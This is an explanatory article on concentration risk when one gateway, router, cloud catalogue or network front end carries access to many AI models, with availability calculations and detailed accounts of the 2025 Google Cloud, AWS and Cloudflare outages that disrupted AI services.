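# Concentration risk when one platform gives access to many AI systems

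## What a shared AI access platform is

A shared AI access platform is any layer through which people or programs reach several AI models. It can be a software library inside an application, a proxy server that a company runs for its own staff, an outside service that sells access to hundreds of models, or a cloud company's model catalogue. Applications send every request to the layer in one format, and the layer passes it to a model and returns the answer. Organisations mostly adopt such a platform for control, because it gives them a single place to hold credentials, watch spending, apply rules and switch models. However, access to models that used to be separate then depends on the same layer.

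Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its failure alone stops the whole system. The blast radius of a failure or a compromise is everything it can affect. When many teams share a platform, the blast radius may be every AI feature in the organisation.

Several companies can be involved in answering an application's request to an AI model. A model company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. An inference provider runs a model on its own machines and answers requests. OpenAI does both for its own models, while a model with openly published weights may have dozens of competing inference providers. An application programming interface (API) is the address and format through which one program uses another. Each provider gives its customers an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can spend on the account until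 the owner cancels the key.

### From the application to the model and back

A gateway is a shared access platform that an organisation runs itself, as a proxy between its applications and model companies. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, connects to more than 100 providers. Its *Life of a Request* lists the steps the gateway follows for each call, in order.

For example, an employee's program that needs a summary of a contract sends the text to the gateway's address with a virtual key, a token that the gateway issued and that no model company would accept. The gateway looks for the key in a fast cache, then in a database if it isn't there, and checks that the key still has budget. In the request flow that Intel documents for a system built on LiteLLM, the gateway rejects a request with an invalid key and returns an HTTP 401 error.

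The gateway then runs policy checks. LiteLLM counts requests and tokens (the fragments of text that providers usually charge for) per minute and applies separate limits to the key, the user, the team and the whole server. A gateway can also inspect the text, for instance to remove personal data before the contract leaves the organisation.

When a gateway cannot make a check, for example because its key database is down, it can fail closed, refusing all requests, or fail open, letting them through. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the choice with doors in a power failure, when an office exit should open without a badge but a bank vault should stay shut. According to LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices*, cached keys ordinarily keep working for about 60 seconds after the database becomes unreachable, while other keys fail. Operators can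 change a setting to let requests through under a restricted identity, but LiteLLM warns against doing so on any gateway that the public internet can reach. Even with that setting on, the gateway blocks the request if the database responds with an error.

The gateway then chooses a model. LiteLLM groups interchangeable copies of a model under one name and spreads requests among them. If a call fails, it tries another copy in the same group, and if the whole group fails, it moves to the next group on the operator's list. This automatic switching is called failover. The tianpan.co blog post *The AI Gateway Is the SPOF Nobody Named* says that a provider's "503" error (service unavailable) should send the request to a backup, but a "400" error (malformed request) should not, because the request would fail with any provider.

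The gateway then translates the request into the chosen provider's format and replaces the virtual key with the organisation's own API key, which the employee's program never sees. The simpler proxy in sofatutor's *LLM Proxy Architecture (Generic API Proxy)* changes almost nothing in the request except the header that carries the key. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database with a single separate secret, and if an operator changes that secret, all the stored keys become unreadable.

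The gateway converts the model's answer to the common format and passes it to the program. The answer may be text or contain a tool call, which is a structured request for the program to run a command or use a service. The gateway handles both in readable form, so a dishonest operator or an attacker who has compromised the gateway could alter a command before the program runs it.

LiteLLM writes its log after it has sent the response, so a slow database does not delay the user. The log records the cost and, if the operator chooses, the full prompt and response. Some providers and routers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and responses after they process a request. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a gateway in front of that company may still keep its own copies.

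All of these steps belong to the data plane, the part of a system that carries the traffic. The control plane is the part that configures the system. In a gateway, it consists of the screens and database that administrators use to create keys, add models and set rules. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, traces both terms to network routers. According to AWS's *Static stability*, control planes fail more often than data planes, so Amazon builds data planes to keep running on the last settings they received. This protects against a control plane that stops responding, but not against one that sends out a wrong instruction. When a LiteLLM gateway keeps its settings in the database, every running copy checks for new ones every 30 seconds by default, so a mistaken change reaches all of them in about half a minute.

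### Five forms

The gateway is one form among five, and they differ most in who runs the shared part and who holds the keys.

| Form | Example | Who runs it | Where the provider keys sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | LiteLLM's Python package | Each application, inside its own process | In each application |
| Self-run proxy (gateway) | LiteLLM's proxy server, Bifrost | The organisation that uses it | In the gateway |
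| Hosted router | OpenRouter | An outside company | Usually with the router, which has its own accounts |
| Cloud model catalogue | Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI | A cloud company | Customers sign in with their cloud account instead |
| Network front end | Cloudflare | An outside network company | With the service behind it |

A library has no server to go down, and if one application crashes, the others keep running. But the applications all import the same code, so a bad release can reach every one of them. LiteLLM is available as both a library and a gateway, so the same flaw can affect both.

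A router is an outside service that receives requests and forwards them to model companies or hosts; OpenRouter is the best known. It saves the customer from opening an account with each provider, but one more company sees the prompts. A cloud catalogue offers models from rival companies under one sign-in system and one bill. The models run largely on one company's infrastructure, so a wide choice of models is little evidence that they run on a wide variety of machines. Unlike the other two, a network front end does not choose a model in its basic role. Cloudflare, for example, stands between a website and its visitors to absorb attacks and speed up delivery, and it becomes a shared layer because many AI services buy it.

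These forms can also be layered. An application's library may call a gateway, which calls a router, which calls an inference provider that sits behind Cloudflare. The customer may know about only the library and the gateway.

### Why organisations centralise

Without a shared platform, API keys tend to be scattered across teams. Nguyen's *We made our LLM gateway a single point of failure* describes about 40 internal services at the software company Buildkite that called OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock, with each team using its own keys, retry logic and timeouts. When a provider had problems, the services failed in different ways. Nguyen's team then put the gateway Bifrost between the services and the providers. The services now had one address to call and automatic failover between providers, and the team could see all the spending in one place.

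Virtual keys also limit the damage from theft. A thief who takes one application's virtual key gets that application's budget and permissions, rather than everything the provider account allows, as with a raw provider key. An administrator can also cancel the virtual key without disturbing anyone else. *What is an AI gateway?*, by IBM's Chrystal China, describes benefits for compliance, such as one log of every request and response for auditors and one set of privacy rules for all AI traffic.

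IBM and LiteLLM both sell products in this area. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not, and its *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025) reach a similar view of central gateways for APIs in general. A central gateway is a single enforcement point that is easy to monitor and audit, one team is responsible for it, and application developers have little to set up. The guidelines also describe drawbacks. If the gateway goes down, every API behind it becomes unavailable. One team's invalid settings can crash it for the other teams, and the controls that prevent this slow down everyone's changes. An attacker already inside the network may also be able to bypass the gateway and all its checks.

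NIST describes two alternatives to a fully centralised gateway. In a hybrid design, the central gateway handles common work, such as authentication and rate limits, while each application checks its own permissions and data. In a distributed design, each application has its own gateway. This avoids a shared gateway outage but makes it harder to enforce the same rules everywhere. NIST considers all three designs capable of meeting its security controls. Some organisations need no gateway. Langfuse's *What is an AI gateway?* says a library with retries is enough for one team with one provider and moderate traffic, although Langfuse promotes its own gateway.

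### Three risks of sharing

Nguyen's team tested its new gateway by switching it off. With only one copy running, 38 of the 40 services that used it began to fail within four seconds, while the other two could fall back on a stored answer. When the team ran two copies and shut one down, the system took the dead copy out of service in about eight seconds. The slowest responses went from 180 to roughly 340 milliseconds, and no service reported errors. The team then slowed one copy by 700 milliseconds, but it kept passing the health check, which tested only whether the process was running.

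Duplicate copies protect against the failure of one machine but do much less against a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail. Both of Nguyen's copies read the same configuration, so an error in it affects both. *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures*, by LiteLLM's chief technology officer (Jaffer, 2026), describes a larger example, a gateway with 100 copies that share one cache (Redis, a fast in-memory store). If the cache stops completely, the copies use the main database instead and keep working. If the cache only slows down, every copy waits up to 30 seconds on each check, and requests pile up. When the waits expire, all 100 copies query the database at once, with about 100 times its normal load. The database fails and takes the gateway down with it. LiteLLM's remedy is a circuit breaker, code that stops calling the cache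 after five consecutive failures and tries again a minute later.

The second risk is supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its victims through software or a service they trust. Access platforms are attractive targets because they hold many keys, and in March 2026 attackers used poisoned releases of LiteLLM for this kind of attack. The owner of a copied key may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place. A canary token, a fake secret planted so that any use of it reveals a theft, is a partial defense. Recovery is also harder if a failed gateway holds the only copies of the provider keys, because engineers then cannot call the providers directly, as the post on tianpan.co observes.

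Third, the platform is a single point of policy control. Whoever controls its settings decides which models everyone who connects through it can use, and on what terms. In LiteLLM, one master key authenticates administrative commands and is also the password to the administrators' web page. A security team can use this power to withdraw an unsafe model from 40 services in a minute. The platform does not have to malfunction for an intruder with the key to have the same power, or for a government to get much of it by giving an order to the platform's operator.

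### When failover is worth the extra part

Availability is the share of time in which a system works. Two rules, both in AWS's *Availability*, are enough to compare a gateway with a direct connection. When a system needs every one of its parts, their availabilities multiply. When any one of several independent parts will do, the system fails only if all of them fail at once, so their failure rates multiply. A gateway in front of several providers combines the two:

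A = G × [1 − (1 − A1)(1 − A2)…]

G is the gateway's availability, and A1, A2 and so on are the availabilities of the providers. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one provider is up.

If three providers fail independently and each is available 99.5% of the time, all three are down together for 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about four seconds a year. Almost all the remaining downtime comes from the gateway itself.

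| Arrangement | Downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One provider, called directly | about 44 hours |
| Three providers behind a 99.9% gateway | about 9 hours |
| Three providers behind a 99% gateway | about 88 hours |

The third arrangement has three times as many providers as the first and twice the downtime. The break-even point is where A equals A1, which gives G = A1 / [1 − (1 − A1)(1 − A2)…], or 99.50001% in this example. A gateway with good failover therefore has to be more available than the one provider it replaces, and adding a fourth provider to a poor gateway adds almost no availability. *When Redundancy Actually Helps* (Brooker, 2019) gives the more general rule that the complexity of redundancy must not reduce availability by more than the redundancy increases it. Treynor and colleagues at Google recommend a wider margin, in which a critical dependency has one more nine of availability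 than the service that relies on it. An application aiming for 99.9% would then want a gateway at 99.99%, which is down for less than an hour a year.

Downtime falls considerably if applications can call one provider directly whenever the gateway is down. They then stop only if the gateway and that provider fail together, or if all three providers do. With instant switching, downtime falls to about 3 minutes a year behind the 99.9% gateway and 26 minutes behind the 99% one. But the direct route needs keys stored outside the gateway, and it skips the gateway's rules and logs. The organisation centralised access partly to get rid of both problems. The post on tianpan.co still recommends a direct route for emergencies, with a rehearsal every quarter.

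The formula makes the gateway look more reliable than it is. It assumes that the gateway notices a failed provider at once, but a health check can miss trouble, as with Nguyen's slow copy. It also assumes that the surviving provider can take the whole load and that a substitute model is good enough. Finally, it treats the providers as independent, though as Treynor and colleagues put it, the correlation between failures is never zero. Providers may share a cloud or a network, or face the same surge in users.

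Computer security researchers have long disagreed about how much safety variety provides. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had created a software monoculture, in which one flaw exposed nearly every computer. More copies of the same system could not help against an attack able to reach them all, so they wanted no operating system to run on more than half the machines in a government or critical industry. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to standardise its desktop computers. The workshop found that uniformity helps against attacks on bad settings, because experts can lock down one configuration properly, but hurts when the attacker has found a flaw in the software itself. Diversity helps an attacker who exploits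 the trust between machines, since any weak machine provides a way in. The workshop report, written with Ken Birman, advised the Air Force to go ahead, but to add automatic random variation in how programs are arranged in memory. Birman and Schneider (2009) then wrote in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that the usual warning about monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads". Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, partly agreed in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), writing that his side had underrated the cost of diversity and that two systems are little better than one. An access platform puts varied models behind a uniform layer. The workshop's warning about software that lets many servers share one machine applies closely to that layer, because an attacker who takes over such software gets every server that runs on it.

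## A faulty quota policy at Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud runs a uniform layer of this kind in front of its own services. On 12 June 2025, a single policy change containing blank fields caused that layer to fail in every region at once. Google said the main outage lasted three hours. Vertex AI, Google's model catalogue, took more than seven hours to recover fully.

### What Service Control checks

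Programs mostly use Google Cloud by sending API requests, and a program called Service Control checks each request before the service answers it. According to Google Cloud's *Admission Control*, a service can make one call to Service Control to check that the caller's credentials are valid, that the caller has permission for the operation, and that the account has no billing or abuse problem. The same call also handles audit logging. Google's own APIs use this infrastructure, and customers can build their APIs on it too.

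Service Control also enforces quotas, which limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time, so that one customer can't use up the capacity that others need.

Google runs a separate copy of Service Control in each region (a geographic area with its own data centres), and each copy reads its rules from a database in the same region. If a fire or a power cut disables one region, the copies elsewhere keep working. But quotas are managed worldwide, so Google's Spanner database copies every policy change to all regions almost instantly. This design means that dozens of product teams do not have to write their own access checks, and the same rules apply to a customer everywhere.

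### How one record crashed every region

Google published its incident report the next day, and its customer Ventrata reposted the full text on a status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, two weeks before the incident, Google had added code to Service Control for additional quota checks. The code did not handle missing data properly. It also had no feature flag, a setting that lets a company turn on new code for a few users at a time. It did have an off switch, which Google calls a "red-button".

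Google installed the new code one region at a time, as it does with risky changes, so that a fault would show up in one region before it could reach the others. However, the faulty part ran only when the system processed a new kind of policy. No such policy existed yet, so the rollout did not reveal the fault in any region.

The policy arrived at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June with some fields blank. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), an archive of Google's status notices, includes an early explanation in which Google blamed an invalid automated quota update. Spanner copied the policy record around the world within seconds, and each regional copy of Service Control read it from the local database. The new code tried to use a missing value, which crashed the program. It restarted, read the same record and crashed again, a cycle engineers call a crash loop. Customers' requests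 returned "503" errors.

The change consisted of code and the data that activated it, and Google released only the code gradually. In its analysis of the outage, BTW Media argues that companies should test code and data together, because a fault may appear only when they are combined. It suggests that a new policy could be sent to every region in an inactive form and take effect only after Service Control had tested it on real traffic without crashing. Each region could also keep the last working policy and return to it if a new one is unreadable.

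Google said that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, its test environment, but that would have happened only if someone had tested the feature with a blank field. Without that test, a flag would still have limited the damage while the feature was on in only a few places, but once it was on everywhere, the same record would have crashed every region. Proper error handling would have prevented the crash even then, and slower copying of policies would have given engineers a chance to stop it. A configuration file brought down much of Cloudflare's network five months later, so the danger is not specific to Google or to quotas.

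### Recovery and the restart surge

Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The off switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after about 40. This speed is a benefit of centralising, because one team could diagnose a fault that affected dozens of products and turn off the faulty check for all of them. Customers waited longer for service to return, according to Google's report and notices.

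| Pacific time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| about 10:45 | The policy with blank fields reaches all regions |
| about 10:55 | Engineers know the cause |
| about 11:25 | The off switch is in place everywhere |
| 11:46 | Google posts its first public notice |
| 12:48 | All regions except us-central1 have recovered |
| 13:49 | Google's official end of the main incident |
| 17:05 | Errors end for the last affected models in Vertex AI's Model Garden |
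| 18:18 | Vertex AI is back to normal in its last two regions |

Google's first notice came an hour late because the status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed. Some customers' monitoring systems also ran on Google Cloud and stopped working, so those customers got no warning from them either.

The smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, a second failure followed the use of the off switch. Many Service Control tasks (running copies of the program) restarted at about the same time and overloaded the region's Spanner database, because they all needed to read the policy table there. Google calls this a "herd effect". The 100 LiteLLM gateway copies overloaded their database in the same way.

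The standard remedy is randomised exponential backoff. Suppose 1,000 tasks restart together and the database can answer 200 of them per second. If the tasks that fail retry immediately, they overload the database each time, and it may never catch up. With exponential backoff, each task waits longer after each failure, for instance one second, then two, four and eight. This spaces out the load, but tasks that started together still retry together, so 1,000 requests arrive at the end of every wait. If each task instead picks a random moment in the next eight seconds, about 125 requests arrive per second, which the database can handle.

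Service Control lacked randomised backoff, so engineers had to limit by hand how fast new tasks could start and send some of the load to databases that span several regions. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to two hours and 40 minutes. BTW Media points out that Google's own engineering literature had long recommended randomised backoff, so the hazard was well known inside the company.

### Why running machines survived and model requests did not

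Google listed more than 70 affected cloud services, along with Gmail and other office software. The list includes Vertex AI Search and the Vertex Gemini API, which gives programs access to Google's Gemini models. Model Garden, the catalogue within Vertex AI that offers many companies' models, was among the last to recover. Google reported that the outage did not affect existing streaming resources or existing infrastructure-as-a-service resources (rented computing power such as virtual machines).

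The difference comes from the separation between the control plane and the data plane. A virtual machine that is already running doesn't need a Service Control check for each calculation. Its owner needs the control plane only to change something, such as starting another machine. When the control plane fails, the machine therefore keeps running with its old settings, but the owner can't make changes.

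Service Control checks every request to a service that customers reach through Google's APIs. It belongs to the control plane by function, since it decides what is allowed, but the data plane can't carry a request without its decision. Each question to a Gemini model is a new API request and needs a new decision, so a company that used Vertex AI on 12 June was exposed to the failure with every question it sent. A company that ran an openly published model on a Google virtual machine could probably have kept using it, as long as its application did not need other Google APIs, for instance to fetch a file or renew a credential.

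The website-hosting service of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, went down completely because its files were in Google's storage service, according to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025). GitLab had spread its systems over three zones, groups of data centres that should fail separately, but the outage hit all three equally, so GitLab had nowhere to move the traffic. The team couldn't open a support case because Google's console was down. Some of GitLab's own measurements were missing because it stored them with Google, and the handbook with its emergency procedures was offline for a time.

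The outage also spread to other companies' AI services. Cloudflare keeps settings for many of its products in a database called Workers KV, and an outside cloud provider hosted part of the database's central store. The store failed for about two and a half hours on 12 June (Hartman and Desai, 2025, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*). Their report did not name the provider, but the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes traced the problem to Google Cloud. Cloudflare's AI Gateway returned errors for up to 97% of requests. Workers AI, which runs models on Cloudflare's own machines, failed on every request because it got its routing information from Workers KV. Cloudflare had earlier removed one of the database's storage providers during a redesign and had not finished the replacement.

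The availability formula leaves out this kind of correlation. If Vertex AI and Workers AI were each available 99.5% of the time and failed independently, both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. On 12 June alone, a customer who used one as the backup for the other would have had trouble with both for about two and a half hours. Most customers could not have known about the connection, because it ran through the storage supplier of a database they never used directly.

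### The AWS outage that began in one region

Four months later, on 19 October 2025, an outage at AWS started in a single region, Northern Virginia. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (AWS, 2025) explains the cause. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend, and programs find it through DNS, the system that turns an internet name into the addresses of machines. One AWS program regularly writes a plan that lists the right addresses, and three identical programs in separate zones apply the plans. That night one of the three was running very slowly. It applied an old plan to DynamoDB's main address after another program had already applied a much newer one, and the old plan replaced the new one. The faster program then cleaned up outdated plans and deleted the old one, which was now in use. This left DynamoDB's address empty, and the software could not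 repair it. Unlike the Google outage, in which a bad record reached identical programs, this one happened because duplicate programs meant to provide reliability interfered with each other.

Engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted more than 14. The software that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, it fell so far behind that attempts expired before they could finish, and it made no progress until engineers limited its work and restarted parts of it. Customers could not start new virtual machines for hours, although those already running were unaffected, as at Google. Some effects went beyond the region, including failed sign-ins to the AWS console. AWS's live notices, available in IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2025), list Amazon Bedrock,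 AWS's model catalogue, among the affected services in Northern Virginia. The notices don't give the severity, and the later summary doesn't mention Bedrock, so it is unclear how many Bedrock requests failed. The companies behind ChatGPT and Perplexity reported disruptions that day, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025). Anthropic's Claude website also went down for a few minutes, but Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) attributes this to a faulty software release by the company itself.

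### Should a check on an AI model fail open?

Google ended the outage with an off switch that made Service Control skip the quota check that was crashing it. In effect, engineers manually changed the check from failing closed to failing open. Google promised to make this automatic by splitting Service Control into separate modules, so that it could keep serving requests when one check fails.

Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* advises other companies whose services use Service Control to accept all requests if the quota system is unavailable, because most customers are far below their limits. Google also deliberately sends out a few false errors so that no service comes to depend on the quota check. A quota feature still caused the June outage, probably because the same program also checked identity and permissions. When it crashed, services lost those checks too, and they can't safely accept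 requests without them.

The argument for failing open on quotas is weaker for AI models than for most software. A long answer from a large model can occupy expensive chips for minutes, and rate limits may be all that stops one customer's automated agents from crowding out everyone else. If the limits vanish during a busy period, the model can become overloaded and fail for all customers, so failing open would only delay the outage. A customer whose key has been stolen could also face a large bill, because nothing would cap the thief's use. A provider could reduce both risks with a crude fixed limit for each customer that works without the central system. BTW Media suggests something similar, capping each project's use and working out the bill afterwards.

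Permission checks are a harder case. If they fail open, anyone who can reach the model can use it, including people whose accounts the provider has suspended for abuse, and attackers have a reason to crash the check. The loss is mostly money if the model is open to any paying customer. But the damage may be permanent if a company has trained the model on patient records, or if a provider offers it only to vetted users because it is good at breaking into computers, since nobody can take back an answer. The same is true of a model that has been deliberately withdrawn, for example under a government order.

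But failing closed can also do harm. If a customer-service chatbot is unavailable for three hours, people can usually wait. An AI agent that loses its model halfway through moving records between two systems may leave both in a bad state. Some applications also use a model as a safety check, such as screening payments for fraud. If that model becomes unavailable, the application must itself either block every payment or let them all through.

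Cloudflare used both approaches on 12 June. Access, its service for signing employees in to company systems, is designed to fail closed, so every login that relied on a person's identity failed. For Turnstile, which separates human visitors from bots, engineers turned off part of the check to let visitors through. Hartman and Desai acknowledged that an attacker might have been able to reuse a valid token during this time. Cloudflare also had an emergency override for WARP, its software for connecting employees' devices to the company network, but the override did not work because it depended on Workers KV.

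An automatic bypass also works only if it detects the fault. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass a system that holds account information if that system failed to respond. During the October outage, the system instead responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Google's bypass could fail in the same way. A crash is easy to detect, but if a faulty policy set every customer's quota to zero, Service Control would treat it as valid and refuse every request, with no error to trigger the bypass.

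A compromise is to rely on recent decisions, as LiteLLM's gateway does when it accepts cached keys for about a minute after losing its database. A model provider could do this for longer, serving customers it had approved in the past hour and refusing unknown ones. Most existing applications would keep working, but a key that its owner cancelled during that hour, perhaps because of a theft, might still work. A provider can set the period according to the model, with an hour for a general chatbot and perhaps no grace period for a model with restricted access.

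Google also promised to spread globally copied data in steps, leaving time to detect problems, and to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default. It said it would check its systems for randomised backoff, and keep its monitoring and customer communications running when Google Cloud is down. These changes would make a repeat less likely whatever Service Control does when a check fails. Google did not say whether its promise to fail open covers only quotas or also checks on permission and abuse. BTW Media argues that a provider should publish which of its checks fail open and which fail closed. Customers who put sensitive models behind such a platform need to know this before an outage.

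## A configuration file that crashed Cloudflare's proxy, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a routine update to Cloudflare's bot detection crashed the software that carries its customers' web traffic. The ChatGPT and Claude websites had trouble at the same time because both routed their traffic through Cloudflare. The main outage lasted about three hours, and full recovery took another two and a half. A shorter outage with a similar cause followed on 5 December.

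### What Cloudflare does for a website

Cloudflare receives visitors' requests on behalf of websites. It keeps copies of each site's content in data centres around the world and serves each visitor from the nearest one, which speeds up the site and reduces the load on the owner's servers (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025). About 20% of websites use Cloudflare.

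In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), explains that after Cloudflare sets up the encrypted connection, a request enters the core proxy, which applies the security rules and other settings that the website's owner has chosen. Cloudflare then looks for a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the owner's server. One of the core proxy's modules, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program. Owners can write rules that block requests with a bot-like score.

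A chat website has good reason to buy this service. Every answer uses expensive chips, so scripts posing as people can quickly run up costs, and a famous site attracts large amounts of hostile traffic. Few companies have a network large enough to absorb that traffic, so two AI companies with competing models can easily end up with the same supplier.

The models kept running on 18 November. OpenAI (2025) reported errors on the websites for ChatGPT and its video service, Sora, from about 11:30 to 14:40 UTC, while its phone apps and API worked normally. Anthropic's notices, collected in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), list only the Claude website as affected. Programs that called the two companies' APIs through a gateway were therefore probably little affected, but an employee who used Claude's website as a backup for ChatGPT's could have lost access to both.

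### How a permission change became a crash

Bot Management's model uses "features", individual traits of a request that help to tell programs from people. Cloudflare lists the features in a file, which it regenerates every five minutes and sends to every machine on its network because bot operators change their tactics quickly. A database query builds the list from the column names of a certain table.

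The database software, ClickHouse, splits a large table among many machines. Users query one combined table in a database called "default", which collects data from underlying tables in a database called "r0". Users already had indirect access to the underlying tables but didn't see them in listings. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began to make this access explicit. It wanted each query to run under the account of the user who sent it, so that it could set limits for each user and stop one bad query from harming others.

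The query that generated the feature file requested the table's columns without specifying a database. Once the underlying tables became visible, the query also returned their columns, so the file contained duplicates. According to Prince, the file doubled in size and passed a limit of 200 features, when about 60 were in use. Doubling would have produced only about 120 features, so the list must have more than tripled. Prince also writes that the rows had in effect "more than doubled", which is consistent with that.

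The limit existed because the proxy reserves memory in advance to save time. When the longer file arrived, the module reported an error that the proxy's code did not handle. The code used "unwrap", which stops the program if an operation has failed. Visitors first saw error pages at 11:28, according to the report's timeline. A website can do without bot scores for an hour, but the module that produced them ran inside the program that carried all the traffic.

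Engineers stopped the production of new files, put an older one into the distribution queue and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Customers who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, the website where they change their settings, then all tried again and overloaded it from 14:40 to 15:30. All systems were back to normal at 17:06.

### Why the diagnosis took two hours

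An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 and an engineer began investigating a minute later, but the team did not focus on the feature file until 13:37. Google's engineers had found the cause of their June outage within ten minutes.

The outage was hard to diagnose mainly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was applying the permission change to its database cluster in stages. The network failed when an updated part of the cluster generated a new feature file, and recovered when a part still waiting for the update generated one. Staff suspected an attack, since attacks can come in waves and software faults rarely fix themselves and then return. A gradual rollout normally limits the damage from a bad change, but here it also hid the cause. Once every part of the cluster had the update, the network stayed down.

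Cloudflare's customers were misled too. At 12:20, Anthropic announced that it had put a fix in place for Claude's website, and a minute later Cloudflare (2025) wrote on its status page that services were recovering. The fault was still there, so the apparent recovery probably came from a good configuration file that had just gone out. Anthropic confirmed at 14:15 that the cause was an outside supplier.

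Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence, which added to the suspicion of an attack. Cloudflare hosts the page entirely outside its own network, a precaution Google had not taken in June, so some staff concluded that an attacker was targeting both systems. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

The first symptoms also pointed to the wrong system. Workers KV, the settings database that had failed in June, was returning errors, so engineers tried to relieve it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Workers KV was failing because requests to it passed through the core proxy. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its own security systems also kept engineers from some of the tools they needed for the repair. People outside the company had trouble checking what was wrong because the outage also made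 Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, unavailable to some users, according to TechRepublic's *Cloudflare Outage Hits Major Websites*.

### Two versions of the proxy with the same data

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the core proxy to a new one, and both versions read the bad file. The new version crashed. The old one kept running but could not calculate bot scores, so it gave every request a score of zero, which marks a visitor as a bot. Customers on the old version whose rules blocked bots turned away real people, while those who did not use the scores noticed no problem.

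The old version's failure was milder but harder to detect, because the proxy didn't crash and blocking bots is part of its normal work. The failure may have affected some of ChatGPT's visitors, because OpenAI reported "403" errors (access refused) as well as "504" errors (no answer in time), and a blocking rule typically produces a 403. OpenAI's account doesn't establish which version of the proxy served its websites. The old proxy would have done less harm if it had marked the score as unknown, so that rules against low scores did not apply.

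Running two versions protects against faults that only one of them has, but a bad file can defeat both. Suppose that each version is down a fraction p of the time because of its own faults, and that bad data stops both for a fraction q. If either version can carry all the traffic, the share of time without service is

q + (1 − q) × p²

With p at 0.5% and q at 0.1%, a single version would be down for about 53 hours a year and the pair for about 9 hours. Only 13 minutes of those 9 hours come from separate faults coinciding, so a third version would barely reduce the downtime. Better checks on the data could prevent nearly all of it. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that bad data always stops both versions completely. On 18 November, the old proxy still served many sites normally.

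Similarly, if a company runs two different gateway products as backups for each other but one script writes the settings for both, a mistake in the script can stop both. The company could update one gateway first and leave the other on its old settings for an hour. Cloudflare could also have sent each new feature file to one version of the proxy before the other, though the second would have had slightly older bot detection.

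### Getting around the proxy

At 13:05, half an hour before the team settled on the feature file as the cause, engineers moved two internal services, Workers KV and the sign-in service Access, back to the older version of the proxy. Prince acknowledges that the older version had the same problem but says the effect was smaller, presumably because these services did not block visitors by bot score. By 13:13 Cloudflare was reporting that Access error levels had returned to normal.

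The bypass helped before anyone had confirmed the cause, which is a strong reason to prepare one in advance. But it was only partly independent of the failed system, and it would not have helped if the bad file had also crashed the old proxy.

The failure made it harder for customers to switch away from Cloudflare. Some could not log in to the dashboard to change their settings because the login page uses Cloudflare's bot check, Turnstile, which had failed. Customers who were already logged in, or whose programs held an access token, could still make changes. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that other customers also bought their DNS service from Cloudflare, so they had no working way to point their web address elsewhere. A company that plans to bypass its AI gateway should therefore be able to change the address its applications call without using the gateway or a sign-in service that depends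 on it.

Customers who switched away from Cloudflare during the outage lost its protection. Aaron Turner of the research firm IANS told Krebs on Security that several well-known sites had gone without it for about eight hours. He said some of their developers might have been careless about attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web page, because Cloudflare had always filtered out such attacks. Attackers could also see from public DNS records which sites had left. One company that Turner advised recorded far more traffic than usual and was still trying to work out how much of it was malicious.

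A direct route around an AI gateway has the same weakness. A company could reduce the risk by giving the emergency route a simple filter and its own key, with a small budget and an expiry date. Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested that organisations also check who approved the changes made during the outage and whether anyone reversed them afterwards.

### The second outage and the repairs

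In his report on the November outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users. He also promised more kill switches for turning off features everywhere at once, limits on the resources that error reports can use, and a review of how each proxy module fails.

The next outage began at 08:47 UTC on 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished this work. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare carries (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. To catch the attack, the proxy had to inspect more of each request, so engineers gradually rolled out an increase from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

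During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. They used a kill switch that told the proxy to skip the tool's rules. The old proxy skipped them correctly but then looked for their results, and the missing value caused an error on every request to the affected sites. The mistake had been in the code for years, but nobody had ever used the kill switch on that type of rule.

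| | 18 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|
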